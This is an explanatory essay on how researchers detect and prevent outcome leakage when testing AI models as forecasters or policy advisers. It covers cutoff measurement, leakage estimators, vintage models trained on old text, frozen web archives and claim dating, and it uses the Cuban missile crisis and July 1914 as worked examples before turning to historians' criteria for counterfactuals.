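| Facts about a topic | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
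| Notable research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction helped a lot in some places and not at all in others. GPT-4o improved greatly on share prices, but it avoided the true price partly by giving implausible ones. Its average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 491.

The rows on the dates of events are worrying for tests of advice, because leakage was much more common when the pretended date was a week before the event than when it was a year before, and in a crisis the as-of date is usually days from the outcome. The task is a little artificial, though. The question reveals that the event will happen, so the only correct reply is to decline to give a date. A model could learn to decline while the same knowledge still influences its recommendations.

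### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Testers who want to use only decisions made after a model's training cutoff need to know the cutoff date. Developers usually publish one, but Pęzik and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, found that it can differ from the measured date by months or even years. They also found that a model can have several partial cutoffs, because it takes in knowledge differently in different phases of training. Li, Wang and colleagues give two cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another.

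To measure a model's cutoff, researchers ask it about dated facts and find the date after which it can no longer recall them. Jia asked each model twenty times for the market outcome in each month, and set the cutoff at the last month for which the model recalled the outcome more than 10% of the time. Small models sometimes gave confident answers that were no better than chance, so Jia left their cutoffs undefined. The measured cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the ones the developers stated.

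In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) treat the end of a model's knowledge as a gradual decline. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public that month. They then fit a curve to the model's monthly accuracy that starts flat at a high level, falls in a straight line, and levels off at a low one. The curve gives the dates when the decline starts and ends. To test how precise the end date is, they repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions. They call the date tight if the middle 90% of the estimates span no more than six months.

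A cautious tester would use only outcomes from after the decline ends, since the model's training data may partly cover anything that happened during it. The decline may also end at different times for different subjects. Far more is written about a war than about a company's quarterly results, so a cutoff measured on financial facts could be too early for diplomacy.

### Skill, recency and leakage

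Once testers have a model's cutoff, they usually compare its scores on events before and after that date and attribute any drop to leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison alone cannot identify leakage. A score on past questions combines skill, which the tester wants to measure, with recency and leakage. Recency is legitimate background knowledge, which is richest for events near the cutoff and goes stale afterwards. Recency and leakage both depend on the same cutoff, so either can produce the drop. Sarkar and Vafa had cautioned in 2024 that a difference between the two periods does not prove leakage and that similar scores do not rule it out.

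To demonstrate the problem, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Relative to human crowd forecasts, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. Under the usual check, this would have counted as leakage in all four. When they scored every model on the same questions, from March to July 2026, the differences fell to 0.017 or less and none was significant.

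They also prove that more data from the same test cannot show how much a model benefits from leakage. That benefit is m₀ − m, where m is the model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff and m₀ is the score it would have earned from legitimate information alone. The tester sees only m. If m is 0.10, m₀ could be anywhere from 0.10, with no leakage, to in principle 1, the worst possible score, so the benefit could be anything from 0 to 0.90. More questions would give a more precise value for m but would not help estimate m₀. For the same reason, a model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff may still be benefiting from leakage.

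### Half a leak earns three quarters of the gain

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a leak improves a forecast. Let h be the honest forecast, the one the model would make from legitimate information, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. The honest Brier score is b₀ = (h − y)². They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from h to the truth:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

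Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). The leak has shrunk the error by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score, which squares the error, is (1 − w)²b₀. The saving is the honest score minus this one:

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

Suppose an honest adviser would have given a 30% chance to an event that later happened. The table shows how leaks of different strengths would change that forecast.

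| Strength of the leak (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

With half the leak, the forecast is only 65%, which looks like the answer of a careful adviser who is still unsure. But the score has already improved by three quarters as much as it would with perfect memory of the outcome. A tester who looks only for suspiciously certain forecasts will therefore miss most of the leak's effect on scores.

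By the same formula, if the honest forecast had been 90% for what happened, b₀ would be just 0.01, and even perfect recall could lower the score by no more than that. Leakage helps much more when the outcome was surprising and the model's training data covers it extensively. Unfortunately, most decisions that historians write about meet both conditions. In September 1962 the CIA thought Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely, so a model that partly recalls the crisis would easily outscore the agency's analysts.

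A leak can also pull a model's answer away from the truth. Early accounts of a crisis can be wrong, as they were about the nuclear weapons in Cuba, and a model that learned from them could do worse than an adviser who had only the information available at the time.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in training data. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen model on the same ordinary text plus news-style articles about forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the outcomes, which were removed from the second copy's. A single article about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 over the second's, and repeating the article 64 times improved it by 0.063. The two copies did not differ significantly on questions without articles.

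At the highest dose, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups of questions. It overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model learned less of what it had read. These results come from extra training of a finished model, and leakage during ordinary training may behave somewhat differently.

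### Two ways to measure the leak

Measuring leakage requires some information from outside the test. Zhang and Stadie's first estimator uses the model's known cutoff date. The model's memory of outcomes stops there, whereas its legitimate knowledge should go stale gradually, so a sudden jump in errors at that date is a sign of leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It assumes that the tester has the right date and that nothing else, such as the kind of question, changes abruptly then. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it is little help for a decision made long before, such as one in 1962.

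Such a jump can overstate how much a model gained from reading the outcomes. The jump was 0.052 in the Qwen copy that had read them and 0.012 in the other copy, but the actual benefit of the planted articles averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had learned to lean towards "no" on everything, which hurt it on questions after the cutoff and made the jump look bigger. A jump can also be too small, because text about the last few weeks before a cutoff may not have reached the training data in time.

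The second estimator, called difference-in-differences, uses a control model that cannot have learned the outcomes. Both models answer questions from before and after the target's cutoff, and the tester compares how much each one's error grows. Suppose the target's Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.22 and the control's from 0.17 to 0.21. The target's score worsens by 0.10 and the control's by 0.04, so the estimated leakage is 0.06, and the target's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.18.

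Without leakage, the control's performance has to change over time in the same way as the target's. The control can be worse than the target, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But if it is too weak to use recent background knowledge, its performance will drop little when that knowledge becomes outdated, and the target's larger drop will look like leakage.

Zhang and Stadie applied the second estimator to five models, with GPT-5 as the control, and found no significant leakage in any of them. For Qwen3.5, the simple before-and-after comparison gave a drop of 0.060, which shrank to 0.020 after the correction. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker control, the corrected drop was 0.055. But the tests could easily have missed leakage smaller than about 0.05 for some models and 0.10 for others. They would also have missed any leakage that was equally strong before and after the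 dividing date. For Qwen3.5, that date was a guess because its developer gives only a year.

The search for jumps found one at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Its error rose by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) relative to forecasts that two related models had submitted before anyone knew the outcomes. But only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and the same calculation gave a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, where there was no cutoff. A comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. The evidence for some leakage is fairly good, but the amount of leakage is much less certain.

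The method also worked on programming problems, for which other researchers had already documented contamination. At each model's own cutoff, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 percentage points more than the controls' did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points more.

A historical test would need a control model that had never read about the case. For the Cuban missile crisis, that means a model trained only on text from before October 1962, and it is hard to see how it could match a modern model in the way the method requires.

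### Does the comparison between models survive?

Li, Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. To show that their newer questions were not simply harder, they looked at questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff in September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which they put at January 2025. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored about 0.23 and GPT-5.1 about 0.21, so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions was not just a result of being the better forecaster.

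Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the difference, but how recent their training text was still could. DeepSeek's training text covered the autumn of 2024 and GPT-5.1's did not, so DeepSeek could have known how a negotiation stood in November without knowing how it ended. Li and colleagues reply that both models faced the questions at the same distance from their resolution. That does not rule out recency as an explanation, because DeepSeek's knowledge extended closer to the outcome than GPT-5.1's did.

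With their figures and GPT-5.1 as the control, the second estimator puts leakage at about 0.088. DeepSeek's error grew by about 0.094 from the late 2024 questions to the later ones, and GPT-5.1's grew by about 0.006. But GPT-5.1 had no fresh knowledge of late 2024 to begin with, so using it as the control makes leakage look too large.

Li and colleagues also found that each model's error rose sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. This resembles the first estimator and is harder to explain away. But they plotted the scores by quarter, so a steep rise in error over three months would look the same as a sudden jump.

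The instruction barred both models from using anything from after 2022, including news from November 2024 and the outcomes themselves. DeepSeek's advantage was therefore leakage whether it came from the news or the outcomes, and the comparison still supports the conclusion that simulated ignorance fails. But the difference of 0.068 between the two models does not measure how much remembering the outcomes helped.

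### When the answer is advice

The bonus for partial leaks comes from the squaring in the Brier score. Zhang and Stadie also consider answers that are either right or wrong, such as computer programs. Let p₀ be the chance that the model gets the answer right without remembering it. If the model reproduces a remembered answer with probability w and otherwise works the answer out, its chance of being right is (1 − w)p₀ + w. The gain is w(1 − p₀), so w = 0.5 gives only half the possible gain. Suppose a grader marks "blockade" as the right answer for October 1962, and the model would recommend it 40% of the time without remembering the answer. With w = 0.5 it would recommend it 70% of the time, halfway between 40% and 100%.

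This helps only if someone can mark the advice right or wrong, and nobody can do that for the missile crisis. Without a score, we can't estimate the honest error or look for a jump. Both estimators also need many questions. Zhang and Stadie built their forecasting set from 1,646, and there are far fewer well-documented decisions with known outcomes on which to grade advice.

Leakage may also be harder to notice in advice than in a probability. Suppose a model recommends a blockade and adds that the United States should be ready to give up its missiles in Turkey. That is close to how the crisis ended, but also to what McNamara said on 20 October, and the minutes are in the dossier. A reader has no way to tell whether the model weighed McNamara's argument on its merits or picked it out of a long discussion because it turned out to be right. The written reasoning will probably look sound either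 way.

Knowledge of the outcome does not always improve a model's advice. A model trained on accounts that the blockade "worked" may understate how dangerous it was. Another may reject the air strike because of the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, a strong reason but one that nobody in Washington had at the time.

Jia's experiment with dates suits advice better, because it does not require a correct answer. A tester could give a model the same dossier many times with the true date, no date and a false date, and count how often it recommends force. The false date should be close enough to the true one that the military balance and the people in charge would be the same. If the advice changes with the date alone, the model is responding to something other than the evidence in the dossier. The test could work for a routine border dispute, but it would not work well for the missile crisis,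 because a model would recognise the crisis from the papers whatever date is on them. Even in a border dispute, unchanged advice would not prove that the model did not know the outcome, because it might have recognised the dispute every time.

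## Models and archives that stop before the outcome

A tester can use a model whose training text ends before the decision, rather than telling a model to ignore the outcome. If the decision is recent, the tester can use an ordinary model, provided it searches a copy of the web saved before the outcome. When neither is available, the tester can date every claim in an answer and discard those that came too late.

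### Training only on old text

In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed vintage models, which learn only from text written up to a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or AD 200. A vintage model has no information about later events, so a tester can score its forecasts without waiting. Evans suggested giving a 2019 model the early evidence about the pandemic and asking what would happen next. He expected data and money to be obstacles, since a leading model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train. He also warned that some hindsight remains in old text, because people decide what to keep according to what they care about.

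Existing models are much smaller. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their model talkie-1930, the largest they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because later works are not yet in the public domain in the United States.

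Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back further in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it cannot mention anything from 2016.

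### How later text gets in

Old books are harder to date than web pages because libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to strip out this material. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents containing phrases from the wrong period, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of the talkie model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

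Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to multi-volume publications. The Harvard collection can date a volume by the year its series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume describing the republic of Czecho-Slovakia, declared in 1918, passed the filter. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, and an earlier version of the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a late volume.

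Someone also has to turn scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software built on AI models reads pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Modern material can enter again during fine-tuning, when developers take a model that only continues text and train it on example questions and answers until it can hold a conversation. These examples usually come from living people or modern models. Levine and colleagues took theirs from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this gave the model some modern habits, and after the process one version wrote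 its answers as listicles.

Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule, under which each answer in their fine-tuning data could use only words from the old document it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to each year's web pages. The rule keeps later facts out of the answers, but the questions can still reflect a modern view of what is worth asking. Claude Opus wrote the questions for Luo and colleagues' core set of 1,000 examples, although people then checked them.

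### A memory test with 2,344 events

To test whether the cutoffs held, Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a list of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured the probability each model assigned to the description of each event. The vintage models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events from around their cutoffs onwards, while a modern Llama model did not.

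They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when each happened. Strict marking required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while relaxed marking required only the information. The test measures knowledge of events before the cutoff and leakage for later ones.

| Model | Events before cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict / relaxed |
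|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (larger fine-tuning set) | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 (fine-tuned) | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The low leakage figures are weak evidence that little leaked, because a model that recalls so little of its legitimate training text would not recall much of what leaked either. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, but it recalls only 6.2% of legitimate events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text covers about sixteen of them. The true number could well be higher, since leaked events probably come up less often in the text. The test also cannot detect subtler leaks, such as social values from after 1913.

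The poor recall shows how much ability a model loses when it is trained on a small library. Levine and colleagues measured the loss by training a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computing but text from today's web. The twin did better on average, but about half its lead disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar on basic language and arithmetic. TypewriterLM answered 43% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, against 77% for a modern model with about half as many parameters. The DatedGPT models scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, where random guessing would score about 25%.

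Weak models can still be useful for narrow judgements. Yan and colleagues had their models rate each of 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the model rating each year's headlines had training text that ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, whose training text covered the whole period, the figure was 0.330. Most of the predictive value therefore remained without hindsight. Part of the difference may be due to the 2024 model's more recent training text rather than leakage.

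### Can a modern model speak for the past?

Prompting a current model to take on the viewpoint of 1914 would avoid the need to train a weak one from scratch. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue. A model they had trained to date prose placed the continuations mostly in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples worked no better than giving it one. A tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, at a cost of about $1,440, matched the period's style far better, but its writing made less sense.

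A modern model fine-tuned on period passages produced text that fooled the dating model, but it fooled people less well. Experts saw four answers to the same question, one of them from a real book of the period. They picked the real answer 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Some of the models' answers were recognizable as modern because they mentioned that something was not yet known in 1914.

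Newer models are much better at imitating period writing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One asks what an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 would say about Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The model talkie came first when models were scored on how probable they found the authentic answers, but it fell far behind when they had to write their own. On the hardest tasks, which ask for a passage or line of dialogue to fit a given setting, its fine-tuned version scored 32.9, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and GPT-5.6 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. Even the best models still exaggerate the period, using too many thees and thous and making women too pious.

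GPT-6 Astra's answers typically read as if they were written within a few years of the right date, but its training data still covers how the First World War ended. A test of advice needs a model that never learned the outcome, not just one that writes as if it hadn't. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that the model should decline because nobody at the time could have answered them, but a model can decline to state a fact it has learned.

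### A copy of the web that has stopped changing

For recent decisions, the tester can use a strong modern model and only has to control what it finds. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) did this with an archive of tens of thousands of web pages for each of several hundred forecasting questions. The team copied the pages when they wrote the questions, before anyone knew the answers. Once the events had happened, an agent (a model that can search and read by itself) could research the questions in the archive and be scored immediately. The archive doesn't limit what the model learned in training, so this is pastcasting only if the model's training text also ends before the outcome.

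The successor, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) reports that it holds about 16.2 million documents, or roughly 10,100 pages per question. About 11% of the questions concern international security and diplomacy. The team excluded Claude Opus 4.7, whose training text ran to January 2026, because it showed leakage.

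They ran the remaining models twice. In the first run, each model did its own research. In the second, all of them received the same research summaries and could not search further. The table shows the models' Brier scores (lower is better).

| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
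| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best researcher but came second to Gemini when both had the same evidence. A tester who gives every model the same dossier might therefore choose a different one from a tester who lets them search. The shared dossier isolates judgement, but an adviser in a foreign ministry would probably be able to look things up.

The order of search results can still leak the outcome in BTF-2, as in an ordinary web search, because BTF-2 ranks pages with a live Google search and then drops any that are not in the archive. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoids this by ranking pages using only text from before the as-of date. Its archive holds about 20 million news pages that a crawler collected without any questions in mind, so researchers can write a new test after the outcome, for any past date the crawler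 covered. The benchmark also allows searches of the live web, but a second model first checks the date of each page without seeing the question or the answer. That model withheld 16% of the pages.

Their first set has 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. All eight models that could search did better with research, and the best matched prediction market prices on the 54 questions that had them. Models that read more pages generally gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without research, but it read less than one page per question and improved little. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than always answering 50% would have. The test is weakened by the fact that its makers could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

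Crises also unfold over days, and an adviser has to take in new information as it arrives. *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news and gives the agent new articles on the day they were published. An archive of diplomatic cables released the same way would be a better test of advice than a single file.

### Threats that were not promises

Liptay and colleagues also asked expert forecasters to explain why the Opus 4.6 agent went wrong. The experts examined 130 questions on which it had done worst, either in absolute terms or compared with a stronger forecaster the team had built. The second comparison helps to separate poor judgement from bad luck, because the stronger forecaster did better with the same stored evidence. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130 questions. Apart from some technical forecasting mistakes, the agent mostly misread what leaders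 wanted or whether they would do what they said they would.

In one question, a Nigerian university lecturers' union had begun a two-week strike, and its president said the next stage would be total. The agent gave a 72% chance of another long strike before the end of 2025, although it had read that the president also said the union would meet before deciding what to do, and that negotiations had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, and the union signed an agreement without another strike.

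In the other example, a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse had stalled all year. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by December, and the stronger forecaster gave it 70%. The agent's reasoning on its first run did not cover why the government might want the law just then. Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit, and the lower house passed the bill twelve days before the summit opened.

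Both mistakes matter for strategic advice, because an adviser on a blockade has to judge whether the other side's threats are a bargaining tactic. Liptay and colleagues caution that the pattern may arise partly because many of the questions were about politics and policy. The experts looked only at bad forecasts, so they could not count how often the agent was right for the wrong reason.

Question sets like these have to be replaced as models are trained on more recent text. Any training text that extends past December 2025 may contain the answers to BTF-2. FutureSearch, the company behind BTF-2, now has a third edition with 2,386 questions.

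### Dating every claim

When the decision is old and the model is new, the tester can try to clean up the answer instead. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that works in five steps:

1. The model searches for material from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, splits the reasons into single claims and works out when each could first have been known.
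3. If any claim came too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, starting from the claims that passed.
4. The supervisor checks the new draft.
5. The model makes its final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

The supervisor sorts claims into nine types to save work. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, always pass, while claims about the outcome or its consequences always fail. The other five types, which include measurements, events and published reports, need a date check.

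One question, set as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The Qwen3.5 model's reasons contained seven claims. Three described events in August and passed. Three concerned Musk's settlement with the regulator, which the model dated to late August but which came on 29 September. The last gave the size of his fine, which answered the question.

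To measure how much such claims matter, Zhang and colleagues show the model many different subsets of its own claims and record how the forecast changes. A claim's weight φ, called its Shapley value, is the average change when that claim is added. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that comes from late claims:

leakage rate = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is too late and 0 otherwise. For the Musk question the rate was 46%.

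The system was tested on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the leakage rate and then the Brier score, which was converted from the reported accuracy figures.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Claim checks, no search | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
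| Date-filtered search, no checks | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the late claims that search had brought in and kept much of the improvement in scores. But without search (the first two rows), checking the claims cut Qwen's leakage rate by more than two thirds and hardly changed its Brier score. Either the late claims had helped very little, or the model still used what it knew without saying so. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that models' scores can benefit from hindsight even when their reasoning shows no sign of it. The leakage rate covers only the claims a model states, so it can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

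Claim checks changed scores more when the outcome was a shock. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen, as of 1 December 2019, to rank shares by their returns over the next six months, a period that included the start of the pandemic. Qwen scored 0.704 when only told to ignore later events and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. On US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is available before the ruling, the two scores were almost the same.

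Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks a model's later knowledge without removing it. For advice on the missile crisis, a tester could check each claim against the dossier, which is easier than working out when the claim became known. This would catch an adviser who mentioned the Luna warheads, but not one who used hindsight to pick McNamara's view out of the minutes, since every claim would pass.

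### Older decisions, weaker advisers

Testers can keep a model from knowing the outcome of a decision of almost any age by training it only on text written before that outcome, but the older the decision, the less text there is to train on.

| Adviser | Decisions it can face in ignorance | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | From 1914, apart from leaks | Recalls 6.2% of earlier events |
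| talkie-1930 | From 1931, apart from leaks | Recalls 34.5% of earlier events |
| DatedGPT | From the year after each model's cutoff (2013 to 2024) | No better than guessing on academic questions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From October 2025 | Brier score of 0.131 on BTF-2 |

DatedGPT is weak despite its recent text because its makers had a small budget. A large company could train far better models with cutoffs in the 2010s. Evans suggests saving much of the cost by training one model on text up to a given year, then copying it and training only one of the copies on later text. Testers can also keep old models. Opus 4.6 has no training data from 2027, so testers could give it decisions from 2026 once their results are clear, though few people would be taking its advice by then.

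The missile crisis is hard to test with existing models. Apart from leaks, talkie's training data contains nothing about nuclear weapons or the Cold War, so the dossier would have to explain both. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models trained on newspapers with cutoffs as late as 1963, but these have 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as talkie. Much of the American text that could be used to train a better model is still under copyright.

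### July 1914, put to the 1913 model

The crisis that led to the First World War suits TypewriterLM better, because it began only months after the model's text ends. On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum. A tester could set the as-of date at 24 July and ask the model to advise Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. Britain could propose mediation, warn Germany that it would fight alongside France and Russia, promise to stay out, or wait. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August.

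Britain is the right country to choose because the model was trained on British and American books and some parliamentary debates, but on nothing in German, Russian or Serbian. Most of that text dates from the nineteenth century, so it may cover the Crimean War better than the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. The dossier would have to be short because the model can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly 6,000 words. That leaves little room for the irrelevant papers that made the real decision hard.

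The tester would first look for leaks of later information, and there is already a serious one. The passage about Czecho-Slovakia lists formerly Austrian provinces, so training data that includes it contains a hint that Austria-Hungary was about to lose them. The tester should remove such volumes and retrain the model, or at least ask it about the years after 1914 before trusting its answers.

Since the model is poor at following instructions, the tester could write the four options in the style of the period and measure which one the model assigns the highest probability as the next line of a memorandum. The result might depend more on which phrases were common in old books than on policy, so the tester should reword the options and repeat the test. The tester could also ask for the probability that Britain would be at war with Germany by the end of August, and see whether it changes sensibly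 after adding or removing a telegram.

If the model gave war a 10% chance, that could be because the evidence in July 1914 pointed that way, or because a model that recalls 6% of historical events cannot follow a system of alliances. A forecast of 80% would be just as hard to interpret, given the leak. Neither forecast would show what Grey's own advisers believed. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people talk with talkie, and they caution in *Time Machine Experiments* that such conversations do not establish what the population of the time thought.

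The answer would provide almost no evidence of how well a current model advises. If GPT-6 Astra read the same papers and put the chance of war at 90%, the gap between the two forecasts would reflect both hindsight and differences in size, training text and fine-tuning. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its training cutoff. Talkie and its modern twin come closest, but testing them would require a decision from after 1930. The Munich agreement of 1938 would be a poor choice because talkie already has some information about the Second World War. The Japanese invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 might work better.

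A vintage model could, however, help to check whether the dossier reveals the outcome. An editor would struggle to find an educated person who has not heard of the First World War to do this, but a better version of the 1913 model could be used instead. If it predicted a general war from the editor's selection but not from a random sample of the same week's papers, the editor had probably chosen the selection with the outcome in mind.

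## Historians' standards for a plausible alternative

Suppose an adviser who does not know how the missile crisis ended reads the dossier for 20 October 1962 and recommends General Taylor's air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade, so the grader has to work out what the strike would have led to. Historians call a claim about what would have happened a counterfactual. Its antecedent is the changed condition, such as "if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites", and its consequent is what supposedly follows, such as "American troops would have invaded Cuba". Scholars have argued for more than a century about what makes a counterfactual plausible.

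### Which alternatives to allow

In 1905, the sociologist Max Weber argued that historians who want to know what caused an event have to imagine how events would have gone without the supposed cause. An alternative that historians can imagine is "objectively possible", in his terms, only if the known facts and general knowledge of how people behave give grounds to expect it.

Weber also wanted historians to change as little of the past as they could, which later scholars named the minimal rewrite rule. Lebow explains in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that the more we change people's values, goals and surroundings, the harder it becomes to predict what they will do. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914 is easy to remove from history because an accomplice had already failed to kill him that day, and Gavrilo Princip got his chance only because the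 archduke's car stopped in front of him after a wrong turn. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much harder change to isolate. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that whatever made the country democratic would have changed so many other things that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy alone.

The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter limit in *Virtual History*, allowing only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. The written record gives some evidence that an alternative was real, and requiring it guards against ideas that only hindsight could suggest. For October 1962, this limit would allow the blockade, the air strike, an invasion and doing nothing, since all appear in the records.

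Lebow objects that Ferguson's limit would exclude accidents, illness, bad weather and anything done on impulse. It would also favour countries whose leaders felt safe putting their thoughts on paper. What people thought possible at the time is also an unreliable guide. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, gives the example of physics at the end of the nineteenth century, when few people expected the fundamental changes that followed.

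The limit would be even less suitable for testing advice, because it would rule out the most useful thing an adviser can offer, a good option nobody else has thought of. Levy suggests asking why people neglected the option. If a message went astray, or an erratic leader never looked at the idea, supposing that they had tried it changes very little. If they neglected it because the country lacked the means or voters would have punished them, the change is much larger. An adviser who recommends an option of the second sort should explain how to get around the obstacle.

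Virmajoki thinks scholars worry too much about whether the antecedent was likely. He borrows the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an intervention, in which we suppose that something changes one fact and has no other effect on the outcome. If a barometer falls because air pressure has dropped, a storm will probably follow. If somebody pushes the needle down with a finger, no storm will follow. Only the second case shows that the needle has no effect on the weather.

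An adviser who recommends bombing the missile sites during the Cuban missile crisis is proposing an intervention, and the grader has to ask what it would have led to. The grader also has to check that Kennedy could have ordered the bombing with the aircraft and authority he had at the time, but doesn't need to explain what would have made him prefer it.

### Six criteria, then eight

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, turned such ideas into a list of criteria, which Levy credits as the first systematic one:

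1. Clarity: the antecedent, the consequent and the connection between them are specific.
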